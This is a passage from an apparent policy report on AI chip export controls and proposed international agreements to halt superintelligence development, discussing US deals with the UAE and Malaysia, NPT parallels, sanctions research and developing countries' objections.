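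$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

Inspections would clear up most of these errors if the government let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting sites such as aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as large data centres. A government that distrusted the coalition might refuse, and its refusal would look like guilt. As a precedent for Protective Actions, Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed a dispute over weapons inspections. Five years later, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it never found.

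Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a serious reply to the complaint about who decides, because developing countries would have no vote in that case either and would share the consequences. It is a reason to have an agreement, but not a reason to prefer two vetoes to the 15-member council.

### Ordinary use and the price of leaving

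Countries that joined could keep most of the AI they use now. The MIRI draft permits existing models to run on monitored chips, and it lets developers adapt them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters to Swahili, using a billion tokens of text, would take

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 \approx 4 \times 10^{20}$$

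operations, about one twenty-fourth of the level at which approval becomes necessary.

The assurance that ordinary use of AI would stay unrestricted becomes less reliable with each year that governments delay an agreement. In August 2025 the MIRI researchers judged that existing models could not do much by themselves to advance superintelligence. They warned that if governments waited until models could, the agreement would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. A country that only rents models would then face restrictions too.

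A state that joined would be allowed to buy chips, and sales between parties would be presumed to be approved, but nobody would have to sell to it or help it pay. The book's draft allows voluntary contributions for beneficial uses of safe AI and for building members' skills. MIRI's agreement offers security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, without specifying how much of either. Only council members would fund its regular budget, so a poor country would pay no dues.

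A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues propose this to stop countries from joining to acquire hardware and then leaving to misuse it. But withdrawal would be close to impossible for a country whose hospitals and tax system depended on those chips, even if the council had changed the rules since the country joined.

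### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model

MIRI and Belfield both borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has governed the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. Five states kept their weapons, and the other parties promised never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with consideration for developing countries. Article VI committed them to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

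The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues credit it with keeping down the number of nuclear-armed states. Only four countries besides the five nuclear states it recognizes have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, also helps poorer countries use radiation in medicine and farming.

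Many developing countries think the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporters restrict technology for enriching uranium even when the buyer has joined the treaty, because the same machines can make fuel or bombs. The five nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect. In 2017, 122 states, most of them developing countries, voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

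Officials from developing countries have raised objections to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would also apply to parts of the AI proposals. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, called the nuclear order a form of apartheid in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian diplomat who then led the International Atomic Energy Agency, argued in 2004 that some states could not go on relying on nuclear weapons while condemning others for seeking them.

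MIRI's agreement avoids part of this problem because the United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else. Both would give up the chance to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead. But the two countries would keep most of the world's chips. The agreement also contains no firm promise comparable to Article IV, and commits members only to "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI.

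India's history also undermines the promise that states will be better off joining. India refused to sign the NPT and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, led by the United States, nevertheless exempted it from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection. Most developing countries had accepted that rule to get the same trade. An AI coalition would face similar pressure to exempt any large market that stayed out, while a small country that stayed out would probably remain under embargo.

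## What suppliers ask in return for access, and when threats work

Most US conditions for access to AI chips concern China. The United States wants buyers to give up Chinese equipment, check whether their own customers are Chinese, and adopt export laws that stop the chips from being re-exported. It has also obtained promises of large investments from rich buyers.

### The demands

So far, mainly companies have faced the demand to drop Chinese equipment. The Emirati AI company G42 promised to divest from Huawei, and its Saudi rival Humain publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. A company building a new data centre can meet this demand by choosing another vendor. A country whose phone network already runs on Huawei equipment would have to replace that equipment, which could cost far more than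 the AI chips are worth to it.

In *The Other AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) therefore proposed a narrower bargain for countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. These countries would remove Chinese networking hardware only from sensitive systems, align their export controls with American ones and meet security standards for data centres. In return, the United States would help finance data centres and AI for public services. Lu and Winter-Levy warned that if Washington refuses to tolerate any Chinese technology, it may have to settle for partners like Costa Rica and Uruguay. Sixteen months later, Brazil and Indonesia were on the list of five countries that need chip licences.

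Checking customers costs less than replacing a network, but it gives a foreign government information about local businesses. Holland & Knight interprets the November 2026 rule as requiring data centres to check who controls a customer as well as who owns it. Under that reading, a Nigerian operator would have to investigate a tenant's board and financing as well as its share register.

The US government also wants other countries to pass export laws like its own, because American officials cannot search a warehouse in Johor or Dubai without permission from the local authorities. The United Arab Emirates has such a law, and BIS keeps an export control officer there.

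Investment has been part of the Gulf deals but is not a general condition. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a leaked draft from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that would have required it from the largest buyers. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have qualified for a simpler procedure, and larger projects would have needed the US government's approval before applying for a licence. If one buyer wanted more than 200,000, its government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer itself to invest in American AI.

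The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the administration's direction. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help keep the technology from spreading but worried that the administration meant to use it as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

Most developing countries could not afford to buy access with large investments in the supplier's country. The UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, about as much as Kenya's whole economy produces annually.

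Documented demands for minerals come from trade talks. In October 2025 Malaysia agreed not to ban or set quotas on exports of rare earths to the United States, as part of an agreement about tariffs, not chips. There is no documented case of a supplier trading AI access for a vote at the United Nations, but something similar does happen with foreign aid. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a developing country rises by an average of 59 per cent while the country holds a temporary seat on the Council. AI access could become another such reward, especially if governments subsidise it.

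China makes fewer open demands. Lu and Winter-Levy write that its state banks typically lend for digital infrastructure without asking for economic or political reforms, though they may expect borrowers to support Chinese foreign policy.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is too rich to be a typical target, but it is the best-documented case of a government that met American demands and received chips. It had earlier turned down a similar bargain, in which the United States wanted assurances about Huawei's role in the country before delivering F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended those talks in December 2021, citing the cost and the restrictions on how it could use the jets.

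Unlike the air force, G42 gave way. Around 2024 it told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The promises that NDTV Profit describes were G42's own, although Fudan University writes that the UAE accepted "the removal of Huawei equipment", as if the commitment were national. This was therefore a much smaller concession than removing Huawei equipment from the whole country.

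In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed an agreement on AI. Reuters reported at the time that the agreement could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

The chips took longer to arrive than the headlines suggested. BIS licensed American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle first, and Smith said that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions". Only in November 2025 did the Commerce Department approve sales to G42 itself, of chips with the computing power of 35,000 GB300s. If each of these counts as one B300 chip of about 54,000 TPP, the approval came to

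$$35{,}000 \times 54{,}000 \approx 1.9 \text{ billion TPP}$$

G42 waited about a year and a half after making its promises, but it then received more than twice the 790 million that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the entire country through 2027.

In July 2026 BIS promoted the UAE to Country Group A:5, which Greenberg Traurig (2026) describe as generally reserved for close allies and partners. Unlike most members of that group, the UAE did not escape chip licences. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who needs one:

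| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
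| State-owned corporations and all other companies | Needed, unless BIS approves the company |

To keep their exemption past April, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) interprets this as requiring headquarters in the United States. That is a much bigger demand than giving up Huawei, because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the company runs sensitive projects such as the national genome programme.

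Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to approve them, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. But Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS has given hardly any guidance on what an application must contain.

Leaving Huawei does not fully explain the promotion, because BIS also credited the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and with more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The promise to MGX drew suspicion too. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule. These facts do not establish that the investment influenced BIS, but they make it harder for other governments to work out which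 of the UAE's concessions earned the reward.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new rule imposed a licence requirement on the UAE in November 2026. Holland & Knight say that it covered the UAE as well as the five countries, with an exception for preapproved companies. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale list only the five, as does the Bureau of Industry and Security in the rule's summary and in its explanation of the new country licence.

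The July rule suggests why. At that time, the export regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but BIS enforced it only for certain countries. BIS kept control over exports of the most powerful chips to the UAE by announcing that it would continue to enforce the requirement there. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement, which would have accidentally freed every unapproved Emirati company from licensing unless BIS wrote the UAE into the regulations separately. Holland & Knight are therefore probably describing new wording for an existing obligation, and little changed for buyers in Abu Dhabi.

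Under the July rule, even approved companies remain subject to BIS's controls on how buyers use chips, and BIS has added its new data-centre control to these. G42 can import chips without a licence, but the seller will need one if G42 plans to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese companies, so G42's licence-free imports now depend on maintaining its break with China.

### Malaysia

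Malaysia also tightened its rules in the hope of keeping access. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, and told companies to give 30 days' notice. According to The Vanguard USA, the trade minister said the week before BIS released the November rule that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

Comparing a site's power use with its declared server count would be a useful check. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 100 of them need roughly a megawatt before cooling. If a company declares 500 servers and its site never draws more than one megawatt, inspectors should ask where the other 400 are.

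BIS put Malaysia on its list anyway, possibly because Malaysia had done too little. Its permits covered chips leaving the country, but the minister admitted in December that the government did not know who was bringing them in. The permits also did not stop data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies, one of Washington's main worries. A requirement announced a week earlier had not yet produced any disclosures.

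Malaysia could still fairly complain that nobody had told it what would be enough. It may also have been negotiating with the wrong officials. BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. When agencies disagree, a foreign minister who has satisfied one of them can't be sure the others will accept the same terms.

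### Offers of access

The United States also tries to attract countries by promoting its AI exports. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department opened a 90-day call for proposals in April 2026. It asked groups of American companies to assemble "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health or farming.

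Fudan University describes two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium covers every layer and keeps a standard package ready for any approved buyer. An on-demand consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers it requires, which gives smaller companies a chance to take part. The Commerce Secretary chooses the consortia in consultation with other departments.

The US government can support selected packages, including with loans, loan guarantees and feasibility studies. This could be valuable for a country like Kenya, where finance is often a bigger obstacle than licensing. But Trump's order requires the packages to comply with US export controls, so a country that chooses one still depends on Washington's permission. It may become more dependent, because replacing the chips, cloud and models together is harder than replacing one supplier. Lu and Winter-Levy, who support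 promoting exports, count this dependence among the advantages for the United States. Rented computing in particular gives Washington a service that it can restrict when necessary.

Pax Silica is a diplomatic counterpart to the programme. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India followed in February. India was the only low- or middle-income country among these nine countries.

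Members promise to cooperate on supply chains and investment and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration is a political statement, not a binding treaty, and gives nobody a right to a fixed number of chips. It also offers little protection from new restrictions. Singapore, a founding signatory, was one of the five countries listed in the November rule. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers can no longer count as "authorized" when they order advanced chips from a foundry, so those without BIS's specific approval face immediate disruption. Designers in the UAE can still qualify because the UAE is now in Country Group A:5.

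Pax Silica could still help members in ways that are hard to see, such as by giving their diplomats someone to call before a rule comes out. But a government considering membership should treat it as a channel for negotiation, not as insurance.

### A model of the target's choice

The effect of uncertain rewards is easier to see in a simple model. It is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a supplier demands that a country remove some Chinese equipment and threatens to cut off its AI access if it refuses. Let

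- *C* be the cost of complying
- *L* be the loss if the supplier cuts off access
- *s* be the share of that loss the country can make good from other sources
- *p* be the chance of denial if the country refuses
- *q* be the chance of denial even if it complies

If the country refuses, it expects to lose *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. If it complies, it pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. Complying is cheaper when

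$$C < (p - q)(1 - s)L$$

Take *L* = 100, *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3. The country would then accept any demand that cost it less than 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *s* | Highest cost the country would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat, good assurance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 35 |
| Same threat, weak assurance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 14 |
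| Stronger threat, weak assurance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 35 |
| Good assurance, more alternatives | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 15 |

A credible threat fails when assurance is weak, because the country cares about how much its own decision changes the risk. If it is 90 per cent likely to lose access when it refuses and 85 per cent likely when it complies, the threat is very credible, but complying lowers the risk by only five percentage points, and the country should concede no more than 3.5. If the two probabilities are equal (*p* = *q*), it should concede nothing, however much it needs the chips.

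This makes tough action riskier for the supplier than it looks. When BIS listed Malaysia, it showed other governments that it was willing to restrict a large trading partner, which raised their estimate of *p*. But it did so just after Malaysia had promised new disclosures, which may have raised their estimate of *q* by as much or more. Vietnam's government could conclude that it should cooperate sooner than Malaysia did, or that cooperating does not help. The lesson it draws depends largely on whether Washington explains what Malaysia got wrong and how it can get off the list.

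The supplier can lower *q* by publishing a test the country can pass, or by exchanging concessions in stages so that neither side has to trust the other for long. The UAE's deal worked partly this way. G42 left Huawei, American companies got licences, G42 got a limited number of chips, and then the UAE rose in rank. The April 2027 deadline leaves the supplier some leverage, but it also means that G42 does not yet have lasting access.

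Even with poor assurance, a country may comply if the demand places little burden on it. This fits Malaysia after November, when obeying the rule looked like a fairly small burden for the country as a whole. Brazil is harder to fit into the model because BIS has not said what Brazil should do to get off the list, so its government has no *C* to compare with the benefits.

The model leaves out pride and domestic politics, though one can count both in *C*. A public ultimatum raises *C* by making it harder to give in, which is why suppliers often prefer to make demands privately. The model also treats the demand as final, so a government that expects another after meeting the first should include both demands in *C*.

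### What research on sanctions has found

There are too few cases of denying countries access to AI to calculate how often it works. The closest evidence comes from a century of economic sanctions, and researchers disagree about how often those worked.

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues built the best-known collection of sanctions cases. The third edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) examines 204 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least a 3 on both. By this measure, 70 episodes (34 per cent) succeeded.

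Sanctions succeeded more often when the sender demanded less. They worked in 22 of 43 episodes (51 per cent) when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner, and in 25 of 80 (31 per cent) when the sender wanted to change the target's regime or make it more democratic.

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought these figures far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he went back over the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He accepted a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, had done so after the sanctions or the threat of them, and had no more plausible reason for conceding. He found that:

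- force, not sanctions, had settled 18 of the cases
- the target had not actually made the demanded concession in 8
- 6 were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions for political goals
- 3 were impossible to judge
- 5 were real successes

That reduced the success rate from 35 per cent to about 4 per cent. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied in 1998 that Pape had asked whether sanctions could replace military force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, sometimes alongside force. Pape's exclusion of trade disputes matters for AI access because a demand to drop a telecoms supplier looks more like a trade dispute than an attempt to end a war.

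### Threats that leave no trace

Both collections tend to miss threats that succeed. A government that expects sanctions to hurt, and is willing to give up what the sender wants, will usually concede before they begin. The sender then never imposes them, so the case is not listed, and the lists consist mostly of targets that had already decided to resist.

Suppose a supplier threatens 100 governments with sanctions (again, these numbers are invented) and 50 concede at once. It drops its demands on 10 of the others and imposes sanctions on the remaining 40, of which 10 eventually concede. A researcher who studied only the sanctions that took effect would find 10 successes in 40 cases, or 25 per cent, even though 60 of the 100 threatened governments conceded.

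Daniel Drezner of Tufts University tested this idea in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), using American pressure on other countries over trade, labour rights and the environment. His data included threats that the United States had not carried out. A significant number of disputes ended after the threat alone, and those disputes produced larger concessions than the ones in which the United States imposed sanctions.

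Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev then assembled the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data, which cover both threatened and imposed sanctions. The first version, published in 2009, covered 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and a later one covers 1,412 from 1945 to 2005. The data classify each outcome as full or partial concession by the target, retreat by the sender, a negotiated settlement or stalemate, and record whether it came before or after sanctions began.

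The success rate in these data depends on how researchers count negotiated settlements. If the target gave up half of what the sender wanted and got something in return, one researcher may count that as a success and another as a draw. Studies using the data have generally found threats more effective than sanctions imposed after threats fail.

A government might not get the same results by threatening more often, because senders probably choose to threaten where they expect to win, and the easy cases end first. The data also depend on news reports and other public records, so they may omit private warnings, including both those that worked and those that the target quietly ignored.

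AI licensing is likely to produce many concessions that never become public. An official can mention to a trade minister that a licence application would go more smoothly without a particular Chinese tenant, and the tenant's contract can lapse a few months later. The press reported G42's break with Huawei because G42 was a large company with an American investor. A smaller company in Nairobi could make the same decision without outsiders noticing, possibly before anyone had asked it to.

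### How far the results carry over to AI

Threats to restrict access to AI should work better than the average sanction. Sanctions often fail because the target finds another seller, but the United States dominates the supply of the best AI chips, so it needs less help from other countries than it would to stop sales of oil or grain. Many of its demands are also modest by the standards of Hufbauer's list. Asking a data centre to check its customers is closer to asking for a prisoner's release than to asking a government to step down.

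Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are quickest to use sanctions against adversaries but get more from friends. Adversaries concede less because they expect further conflict and fear that any concession will weaken them in it. The cases so far fit his argument. The UAE and Malaysia, which want good relations with Washington, changed their rules or their suppliers, while Iran and Cuba have not given way under much heavier pressure. But four cases are weak evidence, and the pressure on Iran and Cuba was over other matters.

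Other differences make AI threats weaker. Oil sanctions take away income a government already has, whereas refusing a chip licence mostly takes away growth it hoped for. Few voters will notice that a data centre was never built. The loss is also small today in countries that use little AI, although it will rise as banks, hospitals and tax offices come to depend on it. Alternatives to American suppliers may improve over the same years, which would raise *s* and weaken the threats.

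The supplier's own companies also lose sales when it carries out a threat, so they lobby against it. Their protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, and any government that remembers this will lower its estimate of *p*.

Many restrictions on AI, such as the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, are meant to deny the technology to people the government is worried about, not to win concessions. The right test is whether those people were kept from getting it, so coding the directive as a failed threat would be meaningless.

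## Why countries outside the leading blocs object

Within days of the American chip rule's release in November 2026, Malaysia promised to comply. A year earlier, it had voted for a resolution against using economic measures to coerce developing countries, as had Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). These were the five countries that the rule singled out. A government may comply with a supplier's rules because it needs the chips and still think them unjust.

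### Health, schools and productivity

On 1 October 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told a General Assembly committee that unilateral coercive measures (sanctions and similar penalties that states impose without UN approval) violate the rights to health, education and development. He spoke for 28 countries, including Egypt, Pakistan and Cuba, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). Fu was discussing sanctions and tariffs in general, but the argument also applies to AI if AI can ease shortages in poor countries. CSIS cites estimates that by 2030 the world will need another 44 million teachers, a third of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and will be short of up to 10 million health workers.

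Estimates of the economic gains are much less solid. CSIS cites a forecast that AI will add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 3 per cent (about $0.6 trillion) going to Latin America and 8 per cent (about $1.6 trillion) to Africa, Oceania and the poorer Asian markets outside China combined. The percentages match a forecast that the consultancy PwC made in 2017, before today's chatbots existed, so CSIS seems to have combined two forecasts. Neither forecast includes an estimate of what a single country would lose if a supplier cut it off.

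A rough calculation shows what such an estimate would have to assume. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries and to threaten 4.5 per cent with automation, according to GetMarks' *World Bank's World Development Report 2026 Flags AI for Inclusive Growth*, a summary for Indian exam candidates. Suppose that AI raises output in the first group by 20 per cent (an invented figure) and that these jobs are of average productivity. Total output then rises by

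$$0.162 \times 0.20 \approx 3.2\%$$

In an economy the size of Kenya's, about $140 billion a year, that is $4.5 billion. How much of it a country would lose if it were denied the leading online models depends mostly on how good the substitutes are. If models that anyone can download provided three-quarters of the gain, the loss would be about $1.1 billion a year. If they provided nearly all of it, the loss would be slight.

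Supporters of chip controls can reply that the most useful AI for poor countries doesn't need restricted chips. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* promotes "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, and finds that they already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. The Bank's most ambitious claim is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but governments would first have to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, according to the United Nations' video summary, *WORLD BANK / WORLD DEVELOPMENT REPORT*. Chip licences would not improve internet access, which is reliable for only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa, by CSIS's figures.

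This argument defends licences for large clusters well, but it is a poor defence of sanctions that keep a Cuban teacher from buying a $20 subscription. It will weaken as more schools and clinics use models that run abroad.

### A foreign off switch

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI that defended countries' digital sovereignty. They were partly worried about who sets the rules. After the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026, Indian technology executives also voiced a practical fear that a ministry, bank or hospital may come to depend on a service that a foreign government can stop.

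The Cairo Review cites the example of Ukraine, which depends on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk has said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and the United States reportedly used that dependence as leverage in negotiations. Ukraine had American support at the time, so good relations with the supplier's country are not much protection.

The supplier state can appeal to sovereignty too. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad who is critical of the American controls, accepts that states have a generally recognised right to control what leaves their territory. And if a model is found to help people write cyberattacks, its home government may have to cut off access before every foreign hospital that uses it has found a replacement.

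Doing without foreign services also has drawbacks. The World Bank report's chapter on power between countries, *AI's Political Impact*, warns that pursuing "AI sovereignty" is expensive and not always effective. A country that refuses American models to avoid a shutdown loses their benefits every day, even if no shutdown would ever have come.

The right to refuse a new sale does not obviously include a right to stop a working hospital system overnight. A supplier could usually give civilian users some notice without much risk to its own security, but the June directive gave them none.

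### Rules made without the countries they affect

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was creating an "oligopoly of knowledge" in the hands of a few people and companies in even fewer countries. Kumar objects that the AI Diffusion Rule put most of the world's population in its middle tier without any negotiation with their governments, which had no right to an explanation and nowhere to appeal. He argues that this undermines the sovereign equality of states under the UN Charter and the right to development that the General Assembly declared in 1986.

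The tiers no longer exist, but Brazil could make the same complaint about the five-country list. Its government can send comments on the rule to BIS, but BIS does not have to act on them.

The Cairo Review essay draws on three philosophers to explain what might be unjust about such an arrangement:

- Aaron James holds that trade should bring fair gains to everyone who takes part. Restrictions on AI may tilt the terms against countries that already trade at a disadvantage.
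- Laura Valentini holds that coercive economic systems must be justifiable to everyone subject to them.
- Charles Beitz holds that countries which depend on one another economically owe each other a fair distribution of essential resources.

Valentini's argument seems the most useful against the current controls, because a supplier could largely meet it by publishing its reasons. Beitz's argument depends on AI becoming as essential as energy or water, which may happen but has not yet.

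Supporters of restriction can answer that a supplier can't ask every buyer for consent, since a government that profits from smuggling would refuse. They can also argue that the controls benefit everyone. The Cairo Review essay describes the view that if the United States stays a few years ahead of its rivals, it has a "cushion" in which to develop AI safely, and that the whole world may be better off without a close race. But the cushion only helps Kenya if the controls preserve the lead and American companies use the extra time for safety rather than for building faster.

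Kumar admits that any replacement would also sort countries into groups. He asks for published criteria, some part in setting them, and a way to have decisions reviewed, which is less than equality. He cites the 1996 change from CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which let in more countries and published its lists. Wassenaar is a weak precedent for chips, though, because it works by consensus and Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies since 2022. The United States would be reluctant to give more countries a similar veto.

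### India's Cray and the PARAM

In Indian debates about technology, the standard argument for building it at home is the example of supercomputers in the 1980s. The usual account, which simplifies the history, is that the US government refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer, so Indian engineers built PARAM.

India asked the United States for a Cray X-MP/24, a supercomputer with two processors, to forecast the monsoon. After years of argument between the Pentagon and other departments, the United States offered the one-processor X-MP/14 in 1987, with conditions meant to prevent its use in nuclear weapons work. Indian forecasters got the smaller machine, but it came late.

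Around the same time, the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a supercomputer within about three years. C-DAC completed PARAM 8000 in 1991. PARAM split a calculation among many processors, each slower than the one or few very fast processors in a Cray. Its largest version had 256 processors and could in theory do a billion calculations a second, several times the peak speed of the Cray India had bought. Programmers had to rewrite their software to get anywhere near that speed.

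The claim that denial made India self-reliant is partly right. The dispute gave politicians a reason to fund C-DAC, whose engineers learned to design and assemble large machines. But India's National Aerospace Laboratories already had a parallel computer, Flosolver, running in December 1986, before Washington made its offer. PARAM also used foreign processors, transputers made by the British company Inmos. C-DAC still builds supercomputers, and its PARAM Siddhi-AI of 2020 runs on Nvidia chips.

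India therefore became self-reliant in building computers but not in making the chips inside them. It could build PARAM because it could buy a different kind of processor from another country. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because the foreign direct product rule now extends American control to nearly every advanced AI chip that a factory in Taiwan or South Korea can make.

The case can also support licensing, because India's forecasters got a Cray under conditions that addressed the Pentagon's concern. Refusing the sale outright would have denied India better forecasts without stopping its nuclear weapons programme, which carried out further tests in 1998.

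### Brazil's computer dispute

Brazil and the United States also fought over computers in the 1980s, but in that case the United States wanted to sell them. From the 1970s Brazil kept foreign companies out of its market for small computers so that local firms could grow, and in 1984 its congress extended this policy by law for eight years. President Reagan ordered a trade investigation in September 1985.

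The dispute escalated in 1987, when Brazilian officials refused to license a version of Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system because a Brazilian company sold a similar product. In November Reagan announced penalty tariffs on Brazilian exports in response to what his administration estimated was $105 million in lost American sales. Brazil then passed a new software law and approved a later version of MS-DOS. The United States suspended the tariffs in 1988 before they took effect, and Brazil let its computer market protections lapse in 1992.

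In 1989, the year after the tariff dispute eased, the Bush administration had to decide whether to trust Brazil with a supercomputer, as the Cairo Review notes. To a Brazilian official, the United States must have seemed to want Brazil to import American personal computers while restricting its access to machines it could not make itself. This history may help explain why some Brazilians saw a commercial or political motive in the chip listing of 2026, although it isn't evidence of one.

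Brazil's policy also left its own businesses paying more for worse computers for years. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found in a 1995 study of Brazilian microcomputers that local machines improved quickly but never caught up with foreign ones on price and performance. A government that responds to being denied technology by shutting out foreign suppliers could likewise leave its own AI users with worse products at higher prices.

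### The cost of taking sides

Developing countries in East Asia export about as much to China as to the United States, so a promise to one can hurt their trade with the other. In October 2025, for example, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included commitments to cooperate with American trade restrictions and export controls. The following month China's commerce ministry said it had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement.

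AI extends the problem of choosing between blocs to more of the economy. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice as one between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. A bank can run both, but American conditions on chips make it harder for a data centre operator to serve both sides.

An American official might answer that no country has a right to deal with both sides on its own terms. If Chinese companies could use a data centre in Johor to get what they can't buy at home, the controls would fail and Malaysia would profit from their failure. That reply is fair where chips or computing power actually pass to China, but it doesn't answer complaints about having to replace phone equipment.

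China also asks for loyalty. In October 2025 it announced export controls that reached some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, claiming authority much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. It then suspended several of the measures for a year. Announcing such controls leaves China poorly placed to make the argument that Fu put forward for the 28 countries.

### The World Trade Organization's security exception

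WTO rules on goods generally forbid members to restrict exports through quotas or discretionary licences, and require them to treat all other members alike. Brazil could argue that requiring a licence to export chips to Brazil, but not to Argentina, breaks both rules.

The United States would reply with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to one of three things:

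- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment
- war or another emergency in international relations

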